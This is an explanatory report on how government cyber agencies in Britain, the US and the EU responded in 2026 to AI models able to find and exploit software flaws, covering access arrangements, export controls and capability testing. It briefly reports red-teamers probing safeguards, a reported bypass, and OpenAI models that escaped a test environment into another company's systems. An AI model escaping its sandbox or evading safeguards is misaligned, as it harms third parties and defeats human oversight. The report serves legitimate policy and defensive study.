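# How national cyber agencies respond when frontier AI models show offensive hacking capability

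## What the agencies are, and what changed in 2026

A national cyber agency is the government body that defends a country's computer networks, mostly by giving advice, issuing warnings and helping after attacks. The United Kingdom has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that coordinates national cyber defence. Both deal mainly with human attackers, either criminal gangs or hackers who work for foreign states. In 2026 they also had to deal with a commercial AI model. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to break in through them, with little or no human help. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, rather than releasing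 it publicly, so that they could start repairing their software first.

Mythos Preview was a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its offensive cyber capability (the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in) came with its general skill at programming, although nobody built it as a hacking tool. The agencies' problem is therefore a recurring one, since any developer that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

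### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its plan for Mythos Preview, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which the maintainers have since fixed. OpenBSD is an operating system that runs firewalls, among other things, and has a reputation for being unusually hard to attack. The flaw would have let a stranger remotely crash any machine running it. A flaw like this, in software or in how it is set up, is a vulnerability. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's makers don't know about it. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability.

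A patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it, and many owners are slow to do so. Until then, attackers can use a flaw that is already public. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026), an article in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, cites a finding that large businesses on average leave open 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities discovered over twelve months. Old systems are often harder to update, and the article also cites a government review that put the share of such "legacy" technology in British central government at 28 per cent in 2024.

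Attack and defence draw on the same skill. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's makers or use it to break in, and the work of finding it is much the same either way. New Zealand's NCSC (a separate body from the British agency of the same name) says in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that defenders can use frontier models to check their own code before they deploy it, and that malicious actors can exploit the flaws such models find, faster and on a larger scale than before. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account, that the company did not explicitly train the model for these abilities. General improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

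People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and check for crashes. When fuzzers first spread, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now also an ordinary part of keeping important software safe. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

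Fuzzers are a reasonable precedent but not a very close one. A fuzzer finds crashes and leaves the exploit to a human expert. Mythos Preview could write the exploit as well, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, gives that ability as a primary reason for the restricted release. Defenders also benefit from a discovery only after a slow process of checking, patching and installing, which attackers can skip. So even if the long-run forecast is right, the next few years could go badly, and that is roughly the period a cyber agency has to plan for.

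### What a cyber agency can and cannot order

The NCSC mostly advises. The government set it up in 2016 from several older bodies, including GCHQ's information security arm and the national team for responding to computer incidents. According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, the NCSC's legal duties under the UK's network security regulations include monitoring incidents, sending early warnings, analysing risks and responding to incidents that regulators pass on to it. Other bodies enforce the regulations. In its *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, a set of principles organisations can use to measure their own security, the NCSC says it "has no regulatory responsibilities" and refers readers to their own regulators to learn whether they must use the framework.

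Those regulators differ by sector. The ICO oversees certain digital service providers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces security rules for telecoms companies, with technical advice from the NCSC. An electricity company or hospital that ignores an NCSC warning may therefore face action from its regulator, but not from the NCSC.

Unlike the British agency, CISA can issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. On 10 June, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires those agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities within set times and lets them put off less risky ones (CISA, 2026). As part of the background, CISA said that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and the first attacks on the flaw it fixes.

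CISA's authority is limited. A legal alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that the directive does not apply to federal contractors, although agencies must review their contracts with them. CISA can only make recommendations to everyone else. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes its acting director, Nick Anderson, as saying that the agency "strongly encourages all partners" to adopt similar measures. Even within government, an order may be weakly enforced. Agencies that missed their deadlines under an earlier directive on the same subject faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

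The NCSC is not a regulator, and CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, so neither can use these powers to make an AI developer hand over a model or delay its release. Joyce Hakmeh of the think tank Chatham House told Vickers, "We're basically expecting the AI developer to police its own products." She thought this could "only go so far".

### Who does what in the two governments

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), not the NCSC, tests leading AI systems before and after their release. AISI is a government research organisation that lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. One of its research questions is how much AI can help with cyberattacks. It has close ties to the intelligence side of government, since its listed interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. AISI produces evidence that the NCSC and ministers can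 use, but it is not a regulator either.

Ministers control policy and legislation, and in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised their responsibilities. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and moved AISI and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan became minister of state for AI, working across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Cyber security policy moved to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter, who handles government affairs at the software company Elastic, questioned whether AI and cyber policy can stay coordinated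 across separate departments, given how closely AISI and the NCSC have to work together. She also saw an advantage, since being in the Cabinet Office brings AISI nearer to decisions that affect the whole of government.

Ministers have also been trying to give regulators more to enforce. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place legal duties on "managed service providers", the firms that run IT for other businesses, and tighten the rules on reporting breaches. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Progress has been slow. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the bill has been in development for more than five years, and a House of Lords committee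 complained in November that it falls short of the security standards the country needs. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which on 28 November still described the bill as passing through Parliament.

American roles are spread across more agencies. CISA is the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power, water and transport. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and also protects sensitive government systems, so it has reasons both to want vulnerabilities fixed and to exploit them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models and is the nearest American equivalent to AISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards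 body. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, coordinates policy across all of them.

In April 2026 the director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the administration's response to the new models, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*. CISA would ordinarily have helped lead efforts to assess what such a model meant for water companies and gas suppliers. But the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff over the previous year, and its nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for the Senate to act. Anthropic briefed CISA and NIST on Mythos, but CISA did not get access to it. The government was also in litigation with Anthropic over President Trump's decision to designate the company a supply chain risk, and several people would not discuss Mythos with Axios for that reason. CISA also declined to comment.

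### The announcement of 7 April and what followed

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It said one of the flaws had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that a vast amount of other software uses to handle video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The British government's AISI ran its own tests and called the model "a step up" from its predecessors, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

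Anthropic withheld the model partly because it could help people without security expertise find and exploit serious flaws, which few people could do before. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The company did not yet have safeguards (measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks) that it trusted to block such requests. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic also expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and some of those developers might take less care.

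Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to the model. The launch partners were eleven large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, whose software is widely used and whose maintainers are often short of money. Anthropic, a private company, chose who could first use the model to look for vulnerabilities in the world's software. Most national cyber agencies had little say in this when they learned of the model.

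The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, less than three months after judging existing safeguards inadequate (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, separate AI systems now watch for requests that involve hacking, and a weaker model answers those requests instead. In Anthropic's tests the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but those tests included no attempts to get around them. Outside testers who did try found no general way past the safeguards, although AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, was at first available only to Glasswing participants. Anthropic later suspended access to both models, then restored it.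 In October it replaced Glasswing with a three-tier access programme that security professionals can apply to join.

### The steps of a response

An agency responding to a model like this has several jobs, most of which depend on earlier ones. It needs access to the model, or a partner that has access and will share what it learns. Somebody then has to test how well the model can hack. Analysts combine the results with what they know about likely attackers and write a national threat assessment. The agency must also decide what to say in public, sometimes within days of a developer's announcement and well before its analysts have finished. It has to tell organisations what to do about the threat. Meanwhile, defenders use the models to find flaws, and software makers have to fix those flaws faster than attackers can find them. Finally, the agency has to deal with the developer when a model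 breaks into somebody's real systems.

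## How agencies get access to the models

A cyber agency can learn about a model in roughly four ways. It can get a briefing from the developer, use the released model like any other customer, test the model before release, or receive a version with the safeguards switched off. When journalists report that an agency "has access", they often don't specify which of these they mean.

### What each kind of access is good for

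A briefing gives the agency the developer's account of the model. In the weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI held separate classified briefings for staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Attendees may hear things the company hasn't published, and they can ask questions, but they can't check the answers. If a company says its model has found thousands of serious flaws, an agency that has only had a briefing must either believe the claim or wait for someone else to test the model.

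Ordinary use shows an agency what any paying customer, including a criminal, would get from the model, so it is a good way to check whether the safeguards hold. But it measures the model's underlying skill poorly, since with a product like Claude Fable 5 a weaker model takes over when someone asks for help with hacking. Attackers also get access on the same day as the agency. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, mentions that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 seven days after its release. That is fast for a government, but attackers could already use the model during that week. By contrast, an agency needed an invitation from Anthropic even to try Mythos Preview on its own systems.

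Early access gives testers time to report flaws in the safeguards so the developer can fix them before launch, and it gives the agency time to prepare its warnings. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The test results strictly apply only to the version tested, and a developer may keep changing the model until launch. That may be why officials in August asked companies to share models as close to release as possible, as Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports.

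Developers also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers need these versions to find the upper limit of what a model can do. An agency planning a year or two ahead cares about that limit because someone may bypass the safeguards or steal the model, and another developer may release an equally capable one with weaker protections. But an agency that has seen only the reduced-safeguard version will tend to overestimate what a criminal can do with the version on sale. The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment and into another company's live systems.

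### Who in Washington had Mythos

In April 2026 CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview, only a briefing from Anthropic, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, the Treasury was negotiating for access, and the National Cyber Director was among the officials trying to get it for more civilian agencies.

The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". In February the department had moved to cut Anthropic off and make its own vendors do the same. The military was making more use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* traces the dispute to contract talks, in which the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for "all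 lawful purposes" and the company insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons.

Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. Most organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own networks. The NSA may have been doing the same or looking for ways into foreign networks, since it does both kinds of work. Its access did not extend to the agency that advises hospitals and water companies.

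Axios found it unclear whether the turmoil at CISA had played any part in the agency's exclusion. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Security teams in critical industries often look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first, but CISA knew little more about this threat than what Anthropic or another agency chose to tell it.

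CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the model was announced, according to two anonymous sources cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. One of them, a US official, said the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear parameters for how CISA should use the model. Technology leaders elsewhere in the federal government had complained privately that they had not been adequately briefed on how to use it to scan for vulnerabilities. Without such guidance, an agency with access doesn't know which systems it may scan or what it should do with the results.

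### The voluntary framework

By then the White House had tried to formalize access. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to jointly set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the CISA director and several others. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get it early.

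The order allows the government access "up to 30 days" before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". Accounts of the order usually shorten this to 30 days before release, but 30 days is the maximum, and the developer counts back from the first release to outsiders rather than from the public launch. If the framework had existed in the spring, the government could have had Mythos Preview up to a month before Apple, Microsoft and the other launch partners of Project Glasswing.

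The order directed CISA to help design the process and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But CISA did not yet have full access to Mythos Preview, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described the agency as "in tatters". The NSA was likely to be the stronger partner, and it also had final authority over which models were covered.

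The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to the terms, according to Fortune (2026), but the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret from the public and much of the industry. People who attended or heard about the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. The government must keep a model under review in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. The framework covers only closed models, which the developer keeps on its own or its partners' computers. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, so the government gets no early look at them. It also does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capability or "national security risk", the two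 tests a closed model has to meet.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic through an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other older models stayed available.

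Accounts differ on why the US government ordered access suspended. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that somebody had found a way past the safeguards, which exposed the model's full ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, officials had offered only verbal evidence, and the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other models could find too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government acted without publishing any criteria, so outsiders have little they can use to check the company's account.

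According to Anthropic, the US government was among the testers who found no general way past Fable 5's safeguards before launch, after thousands of hours of testing in total. Three days after the launch, the government effectively recalled the model. It is hard to tell whether the officials behind the letter had seen the earlier results or decided that the new finding mattered more. Either way, giving one part of the government time to test the model did not prevent another part from recalling it.

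On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls altogether, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

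### The autumn task force

In October the president set up a new body to oversee this work, and did not include CISA. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, would lead what Trump called the "Super Intelligence Force". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) quotes the president as saying that it will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. CISA does nearly the same job with infrastructure operators.

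The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window that ends in mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, it asked the president's council of science advisers to report on AI risk in three areas, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. One of the areas is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators if CISA did not take part.

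CISA does not lose access to Mythos Preview by being off the task force, and the June order still gives it a part in deciding which models to test. But it does lose influence. Its officials who deal with small water companies every week know how long those companies take to install a patch, which would help anyone deciding how long trusted partners should have a model before everyone else.

### Allies with and without an arrangement

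Britain was better prepared than CISA, largely because its AI Security Institute (AISI) already had standing arrangements with the developers. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AISI's researchers look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and help fix them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* dates public accounts of this work to autumn 2025 and mentions "deep system access" that the developers provided. AISI therefore had the staff and the working relationship to test Mythos Preview as soon as it appeared the following April. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through AISI, so they did not have to make a separate deal.

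The European Union had to start almost from scratch. Its cyber agency, ENISA, advises and supports member states. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May, while Anthropic was still withholding access to Mythos, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a rival model. At the end of the month, Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body to have Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

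After the offer, an official confirmed that ENISA did not yet have active access, and the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. One open question was how far Anthropic would be able to see into EU systems when European officials used its model there, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* explains. The concern is reasonable, because an agency that uses a foreign company's model to look for vulnerabilities in its own networks may also reveal them to the company. On 10 September, three months after the model's release, a Commission spokesperson said that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

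Standing arrangements can lapse, however. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier. Early testing therefore continued in Britain, but AISI had no legal power to require access to Mythos 5.1.

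Access may also depend on the US government. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that US allies were among those waiting to see the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the White House framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI will need consent from both the US government and the developer.

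Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey treat the June episode as proof that this dependence is real. Government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 overnight, and at first the order made no exception for allies. Ordinary contracts did not help, because the law required the supplier to stop. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though its American ally offered GPS for free, because the United States could still deny the service in a crisis.

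The comparison is limited because a satellite system stays useful for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within months. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and that two countries hold about 90 per cent of the computing power. They think most states cannot keep up, so they recommend a mixture of measures, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, sharing capacity with neighbours and keeping open models in reserve.

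A guarantee from Anthropic would not have helped on 12 June, so a useful guarantee has to come from the US government, which could still withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open model once an agency has downloaded it. But the joint British and American assessment found that the open model Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits, and China could restrict future models from its own companies. An agency with an open model in reserve could keep working during a cut-off, but with a weaker tool.

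The harm from a cut-off depends on what the agency wanted the model for. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still rely on basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Three weeks without Fable 5 probably did little harm to any country's defences. Losing the chance to test each new model before release would be worse for an agency like the NCSC, because it would learn what attackers could do at about the same time as the attackers.

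### Should developers have to give access?

The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that it has worked so far. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US government test their models before deployment since 2024, with no new law. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Companies may also share more voluntarily than they would under a statute. A law can require a developer to deliver a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to require its engineers to be helpful when testers can't get the model to run. Legislation is also slow. The British government announced its cyber security bill in July 2024, and it was still going through Parliament in late November 2026.

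The James Madison Institute also fears that any mandatory checkpoint will become a political weapon, whoever designs it. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern plausible.

One argument for making access mandatory is that developers can otherwise refuse or delay it. CISA waited two months for Mythos Preview, and AISI reportedly missed Mythos 5.1 altogether. Competing companies have a strong incentive to skip tests that might delay a launch, and a delay would cost them most on the models that agencies most need to see early. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

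Critics of the administration add that its framework isn't really voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying that the government had asked it to. The broad launch had to wait until the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that after the action against Anthropic no company could treat such a request as optional. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Conner wants Congress to give developers published rules and a way to appeal to a court, which the critics say they lack.

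Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a government with the right to test a model before release must also have the right to block the release. The fear of a political checkpoint applies mainly to the power to block. A right to test, with a fixed time limit and a duty to protect the developer's secrets, gives officials much less power to abuse, and it is the right a cyber agency needs for its own work. Anthropic went further in its statement protesting against the June order, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

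A narrow right to test therefore looks like an improvement on what agencies in the United States have now, provided the law also specifies which agencies get the results. Congress would have to create that right. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have made the June framework a compulsory permit scheme without an existing statute to authorize it. Britain and the EU would gain less from a right to test. Parliament could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, and a developer that wanted British customers would probably comply. But if the US government forbade the developer to share the model with foreigners, as it did for two weeks in June, British law could block the model's sale in Britain but could not get AISI access to it.

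## Testing how well a model can hack

AISI tests how well models can hack by giving them self-contained puzzles and by having them attack simulated company networks. A cyber agency can learn more about real attacks from the simulated networks, but these take months to build, and in 2026 the best models were beating them almost as soon as AISI finished them.

### Puzzles and cyber ranges

The puzzles follow a format called "capture the flag", which human hackers use for practice and competitions. The tester hides a piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Marking is easy because the model either produces the right text or doesn't. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes expert-level work as typically requiring more than ten years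 of human experience. At the apprentice level, the second lowest, models solved just over 10 per cent of the puzzles in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. AISI's early ranges contain a planted chain of weaknesses, so a model that breaks into one machine can use what it finds there to reach the next. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

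Results on ranges are better evidence than puzzle scores of how a model would do in a real intrusion, because ranges also test whether it can complete a long chain of steps. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains in *CyScenarioBench* that a model often does well on separate tasks but fails when it has to put them in order, follow a branching plan or recover from its own mistakes.

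A model that looks slightly better on puzzles can look far better on a range, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and can't retry, it will finish all 32 steps in about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent per step it finishes in 19 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 72 per cent. Real models can retry, so these numbers are only an illustration.

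### How the token budget changes the score

The score on either kind of test depends on how long the testers let the model work. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and they cap the total for each attempt. If a model fails under a low cap, the testers can't tell whether the task was too hard or the model needed more tokens.

The token cap made little difference to older models, because they got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. This changed around November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, found that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8 per cent or so of AISI's tasks.

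AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model might solve 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each is worth a little over 5 points. Gaining another 5 points would take a total budget of 100 million tokens, and 5 more would take 200 million. The gains therefore get more expensive, but AISI's runs with a 50 million token limit cost only about $10 on average.

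McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping. They didn't find one on AISI's 71 puzzles, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off early, apparently because it wasn't capable enough to benefit from a larger budget.

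Most published scores are therefore lower bounds, and comparing two models makes sense only at the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues also argue that testers should report results for small budgets as well as large ones. Results at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, and those at small budgets show what someone with little money could do. Cyber agencies have to worry about both because they deal with foreign states and petty criminals.

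Even the large token budgets don't cost much. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model.

### Mythos Preview in April and May

In its April evaluation, AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens per puzzle, and the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles. A year earlier, no model could solve any puzzle at that level.

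Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test revealed little about how it would handle the industrial part and doesn't show that power stations were safe from it.

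AISI then received a later version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), and for 6 in 10 the range is about 26 to 88 per cent. The ranges overlap a lot, so the results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the later version was better. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, makes a real improvement more likely.

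AISI's April results covered the earlier version, while the companies in Project Glasswing apparently already had the later one. If the later version was better, the results were probably out of date from the start.

### How fast the capability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using a measure called the time horizon. It works out how long each puzzle in a set would take a human expert, then finds the length of puzzle that a model solves 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per puzzle.

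In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about an hour and a half at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and in May AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

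These numbers are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six puzzles take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so the test couldn't show where the model starts to fail. AISI keeps the limit low partly because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

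The general direction is more certain than the exact rate. When AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The two groups' estimates agree fairly well despite being based on different tasks, although software engineering and hacking are related skills and the groups tested many of the same models. AISI doesn't offer its curve as a forecast, and official forecasts also have to consider who would use the models and how.

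### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well without causing any disaster. In June the research organisation Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find. Its analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

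For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which gave some basis to the sceptics' comparison of the two models, but the version that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners was much stronger. Some older benchmarks also hid the gap because both models scored near the maximum.

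AISI's puzzles and ranges are among the fifteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI lists the ranges as one area where Mythos Preview made a big jump. So the review isn't fully independent confirmation of AISI's results. But the model also made big jumps on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer exploit-writing benchmarks that don't come from AISI.

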